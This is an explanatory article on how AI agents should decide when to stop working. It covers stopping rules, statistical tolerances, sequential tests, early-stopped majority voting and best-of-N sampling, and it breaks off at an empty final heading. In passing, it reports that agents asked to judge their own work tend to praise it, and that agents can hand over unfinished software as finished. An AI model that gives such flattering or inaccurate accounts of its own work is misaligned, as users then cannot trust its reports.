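# When AI agents should stop: stopping rules and proportionate effort

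## The decision to stop

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running code or searching the web, and choosing each next action based on the results. Most tasks have no natural last action. An agent can always take another measurement when estimating a quantity or run another test when writing software, but at some point it has to hand over its work. A stopping rule determines whether the agent continues or stops, based on what it has observed so far. Statistics, economics and computer science each have a theory of stopping rules, and the companies that build agents now include such rules in their products under names like "stop criteria" and "completion condition".

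### The agent loop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a word or part of one. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, so the number of tokens is a rough measure of both work and cost. The model picks each token partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers, each called a sample. Many models also write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Test-time compute is the computation used for answering rather than training. One way to use more of it is to produce a longer trace. Another is to draw several samples and keep the best, which requires a way to tell which one is best. A verifier is anything that scores a candidate answer, such as a test suite for code, a proof checker for mathematics, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how good an answer is.

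A model only produces text, so it needs a harness to act. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and can end its work. A tool call is text that names a tool and specifies what to do with it, for example a command to run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message instead, and control returns to the user.

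Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example in which a user asks Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first turn the model runs the tests, and three fail. On the next turn it reads the code. It then edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The loop ends when the model writes one sentence reporting that it has fixed the bug. The harness in this basic loop has no information about what the tests were for, and it would also have ended the run if the model had written that sentence on turn two.

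### Three ways a run can end

In Codex and Claude Code, the agent stops whenever the model replies without a tool call. The task may still be incomplete, since the last message may be a question for the user. In the usage data from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code most often stopped itself to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), and another 12% were to request missing passwords or access.

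The harness can stop the run. Vercel's *Loop Control*, a guide for web developers, describes a default limit of 20 steps, which applies unless the developer sets another condition. Developers can also cap what a run spends. Such limits apply regardless of the state of the work. With a cap of two turns, the test-fixing run above would have ended after the agent had read the code but before it had repaired anything. Some harnesses use a second model to judge whether the agent should stop. With Claude Code's goal command, according to Anthropic's documentation, the user writes a condition, and after each turn a separate, smaller model reads the conversation and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. This evaluator doesn't run commands or open files, so it can judge only from the evidence the working agent has left in the conversation.

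A person can also stop the agent. In Anthropic's analysis of why people interrupted Claude Code, 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough to continue alone. In both groups, the user, not the agent, decided that the rest of the work was not worth waiting for.

### An example with a known answer

Suppose a company asks an agent to estimate what share of the records in a large database are faulty, to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The agent can draw records at random and compare each with its original document to see whether it is faulty. How many records should it check?

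The 95% describes the procedure. If the agent went through the whole exercise many times, with fresh random records each time, its estimate would land within 2 points of the true share in about 95 of every 100 attempts. The usual formula for the number of records n, which appears in MacEwan University's *10.4 Margin of Error and Sample Size Calculation for Proportion*, is

n = p(1 − p) × (z / E)²

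where p is the share of faulty records, E is the margin of error (here 0.02) and z is a constant that depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%).

There is an obvious snag. The formula needs p, and p is what the agent is trying to find out. But p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, the value it takes when exactly half the records are faulty. Putting in 0.25 gives the worst case:

0.25 × 1.96² / 0.02² = 2,401

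So 2,401 records are enough whatever the true share is. The University of South Carolina's *STAT 515 Lec 13*, a lecture handout, recommends this cautious choice when there is no earlier study and nobody wants to run a pilot. An earlier study's estimate can go into the formula instead. If last year's audit put the share near 10%, for example, p(1 − p) is 0.09 and about 865 records are enough, a little over a third as many.

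An agent gains less from each additional record because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Halving the margin takes four times as many records.

| Records checked | Margin in the worst case (points) | Margin if the share is near 10% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 601 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 865 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2,401 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 240,100 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

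If each check costs five cents, checking the 2,401 records costs about $120 and checking 10,000 costs $500. The extra $380 narrows the worst-case margin of error from 2 percentage points to about 1, which is more precision than the company asked for.

The calculation is reliable only under certain conditions. San José State University's *Inference for a Proportion* gives the rule of thumb that the formula is accurate when the share is between about 5% and 95% and the sample is less than 5% of the whole. For a sample of 2,401 records, that means a database of more than about 48,000. The agent must also fix the sample size in advance, because using the data collected so far to decide when to stop requires different mathematics. And it has to judge each record correctly. Suppose 10% of the records are faulty, but the agent misses three in every ten faulty records. Its estimate will then be close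 to 7%, which is outside the margin of error, and a larger sample won't correct it. An agent in this position should measure the accuracy of its checks before spending more on sampling.

### Tolerance, budget, stopping rule, success criterion

The company's request contains a tolerance, the error or risk of error that the person who set the task has said is acceptable. Here the company accepts an error of up to 2 points, with a 5% risk of a larger one.

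A budget is a limit on tokens, tool calls, time or money. If the company adds that the agent may spend $200, that limits the work but doesn't define when the estimate is good enough. At five cents a record, $200 pays for 4,000 checks, and an agent that treats the budget as a target will make all of them. A budget of $25 pays for only 500 checks, which leaves a worst-case margin of about 4.4 points. The agent should report that margin and say that the money ran out before it met the tolerance.

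A success criterion is what must be true of the result for the task to count as done. In the database task, the reported share must lie within 2 points of the true share. The agent cannot tell whether it does without checking nearly every record, so it needs a stopping rule that refers only to things it can observe, such as "check 2,401 records drawn at random, then stop." This rule is acceptable because it leads to success at least about 95% of the time, and the company tolerates a 5% risk of failure. An agent that tried to work until it was certain of success would still have most of the database to check after those 2,401 records, all to remove a risk the company had already accepted.

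In software, the agent can often observe the success criterion directly, which makes the terms easier to confuse. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to designing repeated agent work, has an example in which the user tells Claude Code to get a homepage's score on Lighthouse, a tool that grades web pages, to 90 or above and to stop after 5 tries. The score of 90 is the success criterion, the 5 tries are a budget, and the stopping rule is to stop as soon as the page reaches that score or the agent has used all its tries. The instruction contains no tolerance, and for many purposes it doesn't need one, but Lighthouse scores can vary from one measurement to the next. If a page scores 91 once and 88 the next time, the agent has to guess whether it passes, because the user has not said how much risk of a false pass is acceptable.

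Codex has the same gap. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* tells users to name one objective and one stopping condition before a long run, and to say which commands or files will prove progress. The agent then works until it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition". How confident it should be depends on how much uncertainty is acceptable, and a user who cares about that has to specify it in the goal.

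### Stopping too late and stopping too early

An agent that stops too late wastes money and keeps someone waiting for the result. How much money depends on the task. When an engineer at Anthropic had a team of agents build a browser-based music production program, one run took about 4 hours and cost $124 in tokens. Later steps in a run also tend to cost more than earlier ones, because the harness sends the model the accumulated history at each step and that history keeps growing. Providers can reduce this effect by storing and reusing the processing of earlier text.

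Unnecessary work can also do damage. Coding agents change files on the user's machine, and other agents send messages or place orders. In its study of agents in use, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions on its public platform were irreversible, typically an email to a customer. The figure is rough because it comes from a model's classification of individual actions. If unnecessary actions are irreversible as often as the rest, about one in 125 of them cannot be undone. Extra work also doesn't always improve the result. The engineer who built the music program had agents revise web designs over 5 to 15 rounds. Later versions were better on the whole, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle of the run to the last.

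An agent that stops too early hands over a wrong or unfinished answer as if it were finished. Suppose the agent in the database task checks 100 records, finds 10 faulty and reports a share of 10%. The worst-case margin for 100 records is almost 10 points. Unless the agent gives the sample size, the company cannot tell this figure from one based on 2,401 records. Unfinished software can also look finished. In another of the Anthropic engineer's runs, a single agent built a program for making video games. The program opened normally and looked much as expected, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The engineer also found that agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it, which makes them poor judges of when to stop.

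Some causes of early stopping are specific to certain models. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could process at once. The company's engineers changed the harness to prevent this, then found that Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, so the change was no longer useful.

Stopping too late adds visibly to the bill, but stopping too early may go unnoticed until the answer fails in use, and finding it sooner means redoing part of the work. That is a reason to lean towards more checking when a mistake would be serious, but not to check without limit. Effort calibration is how closely an agent's effort, measured in tokens, tool calls, time or money, matches what the task and its tolerance call for. The same agent can err in both directions, checking too many records (10,000) on Monday and too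 few (100) on Tuesday.

### Why longer runs raise the stakes

A chatbot writes one reply, and the user usually decides whether to ask for more. A reply that is too long wastes a few seconds of reading. An agent has to decide for itself whether to continue, many times in a row and often with nobody watching. OpenAI tells users that Codex can pursue a goal for many hours and that they should treat it as a background task. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* warns that autonomy brings higher costs and the potential for errors to compound. For example, if an agent wrongly decides at step 10 that a component works, it may spend the next two hundred steps building on it.

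Other tasks take weeks. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that reorders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits for a manager to approve the price, places the order and follows it until the goods arrive. The agent spends most of that time waiting, and the supplier may raise the price before the manager approves it. The quote the agent chose may then no longer be good enough, so the agent has to decide whether to resume its search.

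Some agents have no final run. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes always-on agents as ones that sleep until an event wakes them, do some work, save what they need and sleep again, indefinitely. The same stopping rule applies to each run, so any flaw in it is repeated. If the company in the example had its agent repeat the database check every night, and the agent checked 10,000 records each time when 2,401 would be enough, the extra checks would cost nearly $139,000 a year.

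## When a stated tolerance has been met

The database agent could stop after 2,401 records because it had fixed that number before drawing the first one. Many agents instead check some records, look at the running result and then decide whether to check more. Such an agent has met its tolerance only if the error guarantee still holds when it stops, whatever in the data led it to stop then. In the database task, the interval must extend no more than 2 points either side of the estimate, and the 95% confidence level must hold for the whole procedure, including the decision to stop. The agent can calculate the interval's width directly, but whether the 95% holds depends on the stopping rule. A formula designed for a single look at the data can fail badly when the agent looks many times.

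### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose the company instead wants to know whether the share of faulty records has changed from last year's 10%. Using an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, it would conclude that the share has changed if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 10%. A standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. If the share is still exactly 10%, the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

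That figure assumes one test. Now let the agent test after 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500 records and stop as soon as a test reports a change. Each look is another opportunity for a false alarm, and a false alarm at an early look ends the work before later records can correct it. Over five looks the false alarm rate is about 14%. (It would be 23% if each test used fresh records, but each one reuses all the earlier data.) Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated rates like these in 1969:

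| Equally spaced looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

The false-alarm rate keeps climbing towards 100%. Sooner or later, a running average will be more than any fixed number of standard errors from the true mean, so an agent that tests after every record, with no limit on the number of records, will eventually report a change that hasn't happened.

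### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

In the original task the agent isn't looking for a change. It only wants a narrow interval, and stopping on width is much safer, because the width depends mainly on how much the records vary and on how many there are. In 1965 Yuan-Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins analysed a rule of this type. After n records, the agent stops once

n ≥ (z / E)² × (v + 1/n)

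where v is the variance of the records so far (for a share p, that is p(1 − p)), and z and E are the constant and the margin from the earlier formula. Chow and Robbins proved that as the margin shrinks, the coverage approaches the stated 95%, and the average sample size approaches the one the agent would have chosen had it known the variance all along.

The term 1/n prevents the agent from stopping before record 98. If 10% of the records are faulty, the first ten contain no faulty record about 35% of the time. Without the term, the agent would then calculate a variance of zero and stop with an interval of zero width. The agent typically stops near record 875 without needing last year's audit, which is close to the 865 it would have chosen using that audit.

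The proof applies in the limit of very small margins, so the 95% is approximate for any real margin. When the agent is estimating the share of faulty records and they are rare, a run that happens to contain too few of them gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. The agent then stops slightly early when it should continue.

### Wald's sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test, published by the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945, is an exact way to check the data after every observation when a question has two possible answers. Suppose someone gives a language model the same problem repeatedly to find out whether it gives its most common answer 70% of the time or 50%. They pick the candidate answer from a few earlier samples and then draw new samples for the test.

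1. Choose the two error rates. Here the risk of concluding 70% when the truth is 50% (α) and the risk of the opposite mistake (β) are both 5%.
2. Calculate two thresholds. The upper one is (1 − β)/α = 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the lower one is β/(1 − α) = 0.05/0.95 = 1/19.
3. Start with a ratio of 1. After each sample, multiply it by the probability of that result at 70%, divided by its probability at 50%. A sample that agrees with the candidate multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and one that disagrees multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.
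4. Conclude 70% if the ratio reaches 19 and 50% if it falls to 1/19. Otherwise draw another sample.

The ratio is 14.8 after eight agreements in a row and 20.7 after nine, so it takes nine to reach 19 and settle the question. Six disagreements in a row settle it the other way. With one disagreement along the way, it takes eleven agreements to reach 19.

Repeated looks don't spoil this test, because the probability at 50% that the ratio reaches 19 on any look is at most 1/19, or about 5.3%. Any run of samples that brings the ratio to 19 is at least 19 times as probable at 70% as at 50%. The total probability of all such runs, of every length, cannot exceed 1 at 70%, so it cannot exceed 1/19 at 50%. Someone who needs a strict 5% can raise the threshold to 20.

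The test also needs fewer samples, about 32 on average if the true rate is 70% and about 30 if it is 50%, while a test of fixed size with the same error rates needs about 62. But it only compares 70% with 50%. If the true rate is 60%, the test still ends, after about 50 samples on average, and accepts one of those two wrong values.

### Confidence sequences

An agent with no two values to compare needs a confidence sequence if it is to inspect its estimate at any time. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% probability that *every* interval contains the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has that coverage only at one sample size chosen in advance. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows that the stronger property is equivalent to 95% coverage whenever the analyst stops, for any reason.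 The analyst can also continue past a planned stop without losing the guarantee.

One of their formulas is simple enough to use by hand. For records scored 0 or 1, the interval after t records is the estimate plus or minus

0.85 × √[(ln ln 2t + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t]

with α = 0.05 for 95%. After 2,401 records this gives a margin of 4.2 points, against 2.0 for the ordinary interval. The agent would need about 11,100 records to get down to 2 points. Howard and colleagues recommend the formula only where simplicity matters, and their best numerical version stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval over a very large range of sample sizes. Even so, getting down to 2 points could take almost four times as many records, or about 9,600.

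Most of that increase is needed only for looks that no agent will take, because the guarantee extends to infinitely many records. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, construct intervals that are valid at every look between a first sample size and a last one. The result is the ordinary interval if the two sizes are equal and a confidence sequence if the last is infinite. Their guarantee holds approximately, for large samples. The approach extends older methods from clinical trials, which allow a small number of planned looks. Stuart Pocock's 1977 correction, for example, replaces 1.96 with about 2.41 for five equally spaced looks.

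| Looks allowed | Worst-case margin at 2,401 records (points) | Records for a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 2.0 | 2,401 |
| Five, equally spaced (Pocock) | 2.5 | 3,639 |
| Any number (formula above) | 4.2 | about 11,100 |

An agent whose budget covers 4,000 checks already knows its last possible look and has no reason to pay for more.

Unlimited checks of the results are worthwhile when the true value may be far from the threshold. If the company only wants to know whether fewer than 20% of the records are faulty, and the true share is 10%, the whole interval from the formula will typically lie below 20% after about 415 records.

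### Stopping a vote early

Repeated sampling from a language model raises the same problem. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, software draws many samples and returns the most common answer. The usual practice is to fix the number of samples in advance, which wastes money when the first few all agree. Several recent methods stop once the leading answer seems unlikely to change, but their guarantees differ considerably.

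*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) aims to find the answer that would win a vote over unlimited samples. The method draws one sample at a time and stops when a Bayes factor reaches a set threshold or the number of samples reaches a cap. The Bayes factor measures how strongly the votes so far favour the hypothesis that the leader is the true winner, allowing for answers that have not appeared yet. On 500 competition mathematics problems, with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, an average of 3 samples matched the accuracy of a fixed 10, and about 10 matched a fixed 100. The reduction in tokens was smaller, because the method stops earliest on easy problems, where each sample tends to be short. The theoretical guarantee is weak. If one answer is strictly the most common, the method finds it with probability 1 as the threshold and the cap both grow without limit, but the theorem gives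 no error rate for any finite threshold.

An agent can do better if it knows how the model's votes usually split. In *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026) use the model's record on similar problems to calculate the probability that the leading answer is the one it gives most often, and stop when that probability reaches the target. With only two possible answers, this is Wald's test. If the split is known to be 70 to 30, each vote changes the likelihood ratio by a factor of 7/3, and a lead of four votes takes it past 19, the threshold for 95% confidence. With many possible answers, the exact calculation becomes very slow, so they count only the top two answers separately and group the rest. They prove that when the split is known, this shortcut is as efficient as the exact calculation in the limit of very high confidence.

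In a simulation with eight possible answers and a 95% target, Huang and colleagues' method used 12.4 samples on average, while an earlier method that doesn't use the model's record used 24.6. The earlier method found the most common answer 99.5% of the time, so about half its samples were more than the target required. On a set of common-sense questions, with the open model Qwen-2.5-72B, the new method stopped after a single sample at the 95% target, and that sample matched the model's most common answer 95.3% of the time. The method guarantees that the leading answer is the most common one with at least the stated probability, provided that past problems are representative of the new one. Huang and colleagues leave open what happens when they aren't.

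*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to limit the error rate without such a record. It tests whether an answer named in advance is the model's most common one. The test resembles Wald's ratio, computed against the strongest rival, and adds a bound on answers that have not yet appeared. If the samples are independent, the chance of ever certifying the wrong answer is at most the level the user sets, such as 5%, however often the user checks. On emergency-room cases, the open model Qwen3-30B's answers were so concentrated that the method certified an answer in at least 98% of cases, after about 12 samples on average. Near ties take many more samples, because the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the top two answers.

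All three methods wait for each sample to finish. Where speed matters, a system often launches hundreds of reasoning traces at once, and it can save money only by cutting them off midway. *MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) interrupts each running trace every 2,048 tokens to get its current answer, then lets it continue. It estimates how likely each trace is to change its answer and assumes that the changes will reduce the leading answer's lead as much as possible. The lead shrinks by two votes when a trace switches from the leading answer to a rival, shrinks by one when a trace switches from a third answer to the rival, and grows by one when a trace leaves the rival.

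Suppose the leader has 300 of 512 votes and its nearest rival has 150. If only 20 traces are still running, they can cut the lead of 150 by at most 40, so it is safe to stop. Now suppose 400 are still running, of which 240 favour the leader, 100 the rival and 60 something else, and each has a 20% chance of switching. The expected worst-case loss is 0.2 × (480 − 100 + 60) = 88 votes. The proof also requires an allowance for bad luck of √(2 × 400 × ln(512/0.05)), or about 86 votes. The total, about 174, exceeds the lead, so the traces should keep running.

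Across three models and three mathematics competitions, the method saved 25–47% of the tokens and stayed within one percentage point of the full vote's accuracy. It guarantees that the early answer matches the full vote with at least the chosen probability, but only if it uses the true switching probabilities, the traces switch independently and it keeps its worst-case assumption. The version that produced those savings estimates the probabilities and relaxes the assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover it and the evidence for its reliability is experimental.

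Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, stopping once the leading answer had stayed the same for three checks in a row, while dropping traces that kept disagreeing with it. On problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, this cut the accuracy of a small DeepSeek model from 70% to 35%. On one problem, 89% of the traces first settled on the same wrong answer, and the correct answer overtook it much later.

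Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, apply a different type of guarantee to a single reasoning trace. A small classifier uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether the answer the model would give now matches the one it would give at full length. To choose how high that estimate must be before the trace ends, they borrow from conformal prediction, which sets thresholds using past cases and makes few assumptions about the data. They try thresholds in order on 450 calibration questions and keep the last one that passes a statistical test.

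The method guarantees that the average loss on new questions stays below a chosen limit for all but a chosen fraction of possible calibration sets. The loss measures how far the classifier's estimate missed. The guarantee requires new questions that resemble the calibration set. The method cut thinking tokens by up to 60% on questions from the same collection and up to 20% on other benchmarks. A classifier trained to predict whether the answer was correct was overconfident, partly because the model never solves some questions, however long it thinks.

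### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Nine agreements in a row settle how often a model repeats an answer. What do they show about whether the answer is right?

Agreement among a model's samples is, on its own, very weak evidence that an answer is correct. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes a formula for the case where the correct answer is the model's most common one. If that answer leads its nearest rival by Δ, the chance that a vote of b samples returns something else is at most (m − 1) × e^(−bΔ²/2), where m is the number of possible answers. With five possible answers and a lead of 20 percentage points, 300 samples bring that chance below 1%. But the same formula applies if a wrong answer leads by 20 points, and 300 samples then return the wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Even if the samples are statistically independent,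 they come from the same model and share its systematic errors.

Experiments on voting support this. On the common-sense questions, the methods that Huang and colleagues compared found the model's most common answer 95–100% of the time, but those answers were right only about 86–90% of the time. Komiyama and colleagues estimate that GPT-OSS-20B would score only 90% on a 2025 mathematics competition even with unlimited votes.

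This limits how far voting can reduce the risk. The chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of two chances: that the vote misses the model's most common answer, and that this answer is itself wrong. If the second is 12%, cutting the first from 5% to 0.1% lowers the sum from 17% to about 12%. More votes cannot bring that model's risk down to the 5% a user might accept, so an agent that keeps voting is working on the wrong source of error. The database agent has the same problem when it misses three in ten faulty records, because it might well miss the same faults each time if it checked every record nine times.

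Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, ran the test on 150 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They drew 30 samples per problem from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with short length limits. They used ten samples to choose a candidate answer and the other twenty to test whether the model gives that answer more than half the time. The test certified an answer on 24% of the problems. As designed, it certified none of the 101 candidates that matched half or fewer of the later samples. Yet the most common answer was correct on only 38% of all problems, and the researchers point out that a model can give a wrong answer confidently and consistently.

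They also warn against combining such certificates into a claim about the model. Across all 150 problems, the candidate answer won less than half of the later votes on average, even though a quarter of the problems passed. More samples of the same problem reveal little about the model's average behaviour. By their formula, 30 samples of one AIME problem reveal about as much about it as samples of two separate problems. If the total number of samples is the only constraint, it is best to draw one from each of as many problems as possible. When samples branch from a shared opening, as in some search methods, a certificate covers only the reasoning that follows from that opening.

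An agent that has to meet a tolerance for *correct* answers needs evidence beyond the vote. It can run the same procedure on problems with known answers and count how often the certified answer is right, or it can use a verifier that doesn't share the model's errors, such as a proof checker. A second model may also help. When Komiyama and colleagues combined GPT-OSS-20B with a weaker model that would score 73% alone, the estimated score rose from 90% to 93.3%, a gain of only one problem on a 30-problem competition.

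### Tolerances without a number

A user who asks for "a thorough review" of a contract has stated a tolerance, but without a margin or error rate to put into a formula. The agent has to replace "thorough" with something it can observe.

Coverage is the easiest substitute. The agent can list the clauses and the faults to look for, then stop when it has checked every clause for each fault. This shows that it checked the whole contract, but not that it found all the faults. To estimate how many it misses, someone can plant 20 errors in a copy of the contract. If the agent finds 18, it misses roughly one in ten errors of that kind, although with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in ten.

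An agent can estimate how many faults remain by comparing two separate reviews. Suppose one review finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 12 appear in both. The second review found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all faults, the 15 it found imply a total of about 25. Together the reviews found 23, so about two remain. This calculation assumes that the reviews miss faults independently. Two runs of the same model probably don't, and faults that neither run can recognise are never counted, so the estimate will be too low. Stopping because the last few passes found nothing new has the same weakness as stopping a vote because the leader hasn't changed.

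None of these measures can determine which faults belong on the list, or whether missing one in ten is acceptable. The agent can choose a standard, but it should show the user what it chose. If it reports "I compared all 140 clauses with this list of 30 faults, and found 18 of 20 planted errors", the user can accept or reject that standard, which they couldn't do if it only said "I reviewed the contract thoroughly".

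## When another sample is worth its cost

A user who asks an agent for an advertising slogan, or for a faster version of a program, often states no error tolerance. The agent then has no error rate to meet, so it has to judge whether the improvement it expects from another attempt is worth the extra time and compute to the user. Economists studying how people search for jobs or low prices developed a rule for this long before language models existed.

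### Pandora's box

Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) describes a search through closed boxes, now called the Pandora's box problem. Each box holds a reward of unknown size, but the searcher knows how likely each size is. The searcher pays a fee to open each box, can stop at any time, and keeps only the best reward found so far. For an agent, opening a box can mean drawing a sample from a language model and scoring it with a verifier.

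Suppose the agent already has a result with score z, and another draw would cost c and have an unknown score X. If the agent stops, it gets z. If it draws once more and then stops, it gets the larger of X and z, less the cost. On average that is

z + E[max(X − z, 0)] − c

where max(X − z, 0) is the improvement, which is zero if the new draw is worse, and E is the average over all possible values of X. The two choices are equally good when

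c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The z that solves this equation is the reservation value. An agent should keep drawing until its best score reaches this value.

The equation accounts for only one more draw, which is enough when all draws come from the same known distribution. The best score so far never falls, so if another draw isn't worth its cost now, it won't be later either. If the number of draws is unlimited, the reservation value also equals V, the expected value of the whole search before it starts, net of costs. After the first draw, the agent can keep X or continue with a search worth V, so V = E[max(X, V)] − c, which is the same equation.

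When the boxes differ, Weitzman proved that the searcher should open the one with the highest reservation value first, and stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. The first box to open can therefore be worth less on average than another. In his example, a company can research two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to research and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, and otherwise saves nothing. Leaving out the delays and interest in Weitzman's version, alpha alone is worth 62.5 on average and omega alone is worth 28. But omega's reservation value is 140 and alpha's is 70, so the company should research omega first. If it starts with alpha, it will want to try omega whatever the result, so it always pays for both. If it starts with omega, it has a 20% chance of not needing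 to spend 15 on alpha, which raises the plan's average value from 75 to 78. An agent with several possible approaches to a task may likewise do best to start with one that will probably fail, if success would end the search.

The better-known secretary problem has different rules. An employer interviews candidates in random order, learns only how each one ranks against those before, and must hire or permanently reject each on the spot. With 100 candidates, the best strategy for hiring the top one is to reject the first 37, to learn what a good candidate looks like, and then hire the next one who beats them all. This succeeds about 37% of the time. An agent choosing among its own drafts can go back to an earlier one, and it sees scores instead of ranks, so it has no reason to reject a fixed share of them first. An agent collecting quotes that expire within the hour is closer to the employer's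 position.

### A worked example

Suppose every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely and each draw costs 0.02, in the same units as the score.

1. Find the expected improvement. A draw beats z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − z)/2 on average. The expected improvement is therefore (1 − z)²/2.
2. Set this equal to the cost. If (1 − z)²/2 = 0.02, then (1 − z)² = 0.04, so 1 − z = 0.2 and z = 0.8.
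3. Find the number of draws. Each draw has a 20% chance of exceeding 0.8, so the agent needs five on average.
4. Find the net value. The accepted score lies somewhere between 0.8 and 1, or 0.9 on average. Five draws cost 0.10, which leaves 0.80.

An agent that fixes the number of draws in advance does worse. The best of N draws averages N/(N + 1), so the net value is N/(N + 1) − 0.02N. This is highest at six draws, where it is 0.737, compared with 0.733 for five and 0.735 for seven. But the agent then takes all six draws even when the first scores 0.95, and has to stop after six even if all of them are poor.

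| Cost per draw | Reservation value | Average draws | Net value | Best fixed number | Its net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.51 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 | 13 | 0.86 |
| 0.00125 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.95 | 27 | 0.93 |

Cutting the cost of a draw to a quarter only doubles the average number of draws. The number varies widely between searches. At a cost of 0.02, one search in five ends after the first draw, while about one in nine goes past ten. An agent that has made ten poor draws should still continue, because the money already spent can't be recovered and the next draw is as promising as the first. A cap on the number of draws lowers the chance of reaching the threshold but doesn't change the threshold itself.

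### From boxes to language models

In best-of-N sampling, software draws N responses to a prompt, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) replaced the fixed N with Weitzman's rule, but they had to solve two problems first.

The reservation value depends on the distribution of scores, which is unknown for a new prompt. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the value from the samples so far, add a margin for uncertainty to get an upper confidence bound, and stop when the best score reaches that bound. They set the threshold high because a low one would end the search before the agent could correct it, whereas a few extra samples also improve the estimate. They prove a bound on how far this method falls short of Weitzman's rule when scores follow an exponential distribution.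 The version for language models fits an exponential curve to the upper half of the transformed scores, and the evidence for it is experimental.

The other problem is that reward scales differ between prompts. A reward of 3 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another, so a fixed cost per sample doesn't carry the same weight for every prompt. For each prompt, the method estimates the score κ that only 1% of the model's responses would exceed. It then converts a score v into an "acceptance rate" of 2eᵛ/(eᵛ + e^κ), capped at 1. A response that scores 0.1 below κ gets 0.95, and one that scores 1 point below gets 0.54.

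They tested the method with four language models and two reward models. The prompts were 100 from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and 100 from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The method needed 15–35% fewer samples than best-of-N to reach the same acceptance rate, with the largest savings at the strictest targets. When both used the same number of samples, its response beat the one from best-of-N a little over 54% of the time at most cost settings.

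However, this benchmark is only relative, so if a model cannot solve a problem, even the top 1% of its responses are wrong. *A Contextual Quality Reward Model for Reliable and Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) deals with this by adding an outside option to the comparisons that train the reward model, so that it learns which responses are good enough, as well as which are better. When tuned for safety, the method cut reliability failures by 70%.

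*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian rule to decide when to stop sampling. It assumes that the scores of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. It draws three samples, updates its estimates after each further one, and stops when the expected gain from continuing is too small to justify the extra computation. If the first scores are 0.92, 0.90 and 0.91, the spread is small and another sample is unlikely to be much better. If they are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.85, a much better response may still turn up. On three sets of mathematics problems, the open model Qwen2.5-7B answered 43.0% correctly with one sample and 55.2% with the best of 32. With BEACON, it answered 54.0% correctly using 6.5 samples on average, 80% fewer than 32. The small loss in accuracy suggests that most of the questions didn't need 32 samples.

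*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) replaces each score with its percentile among the model's possible responses, which makes any continuous distribution uniform, as in the worked example. A perfect stopping rule, which knows the distribution and draws one sample at a time, can then match the best of 40 with 20.5 samples on average, a saving of about 49%. The paper's own method draws at most two batches. It would save 25% if it knew the distribution but saves 10% when it has to estimate it, so it loses more than half of its possible saving.

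### Uncertain prices and related draws

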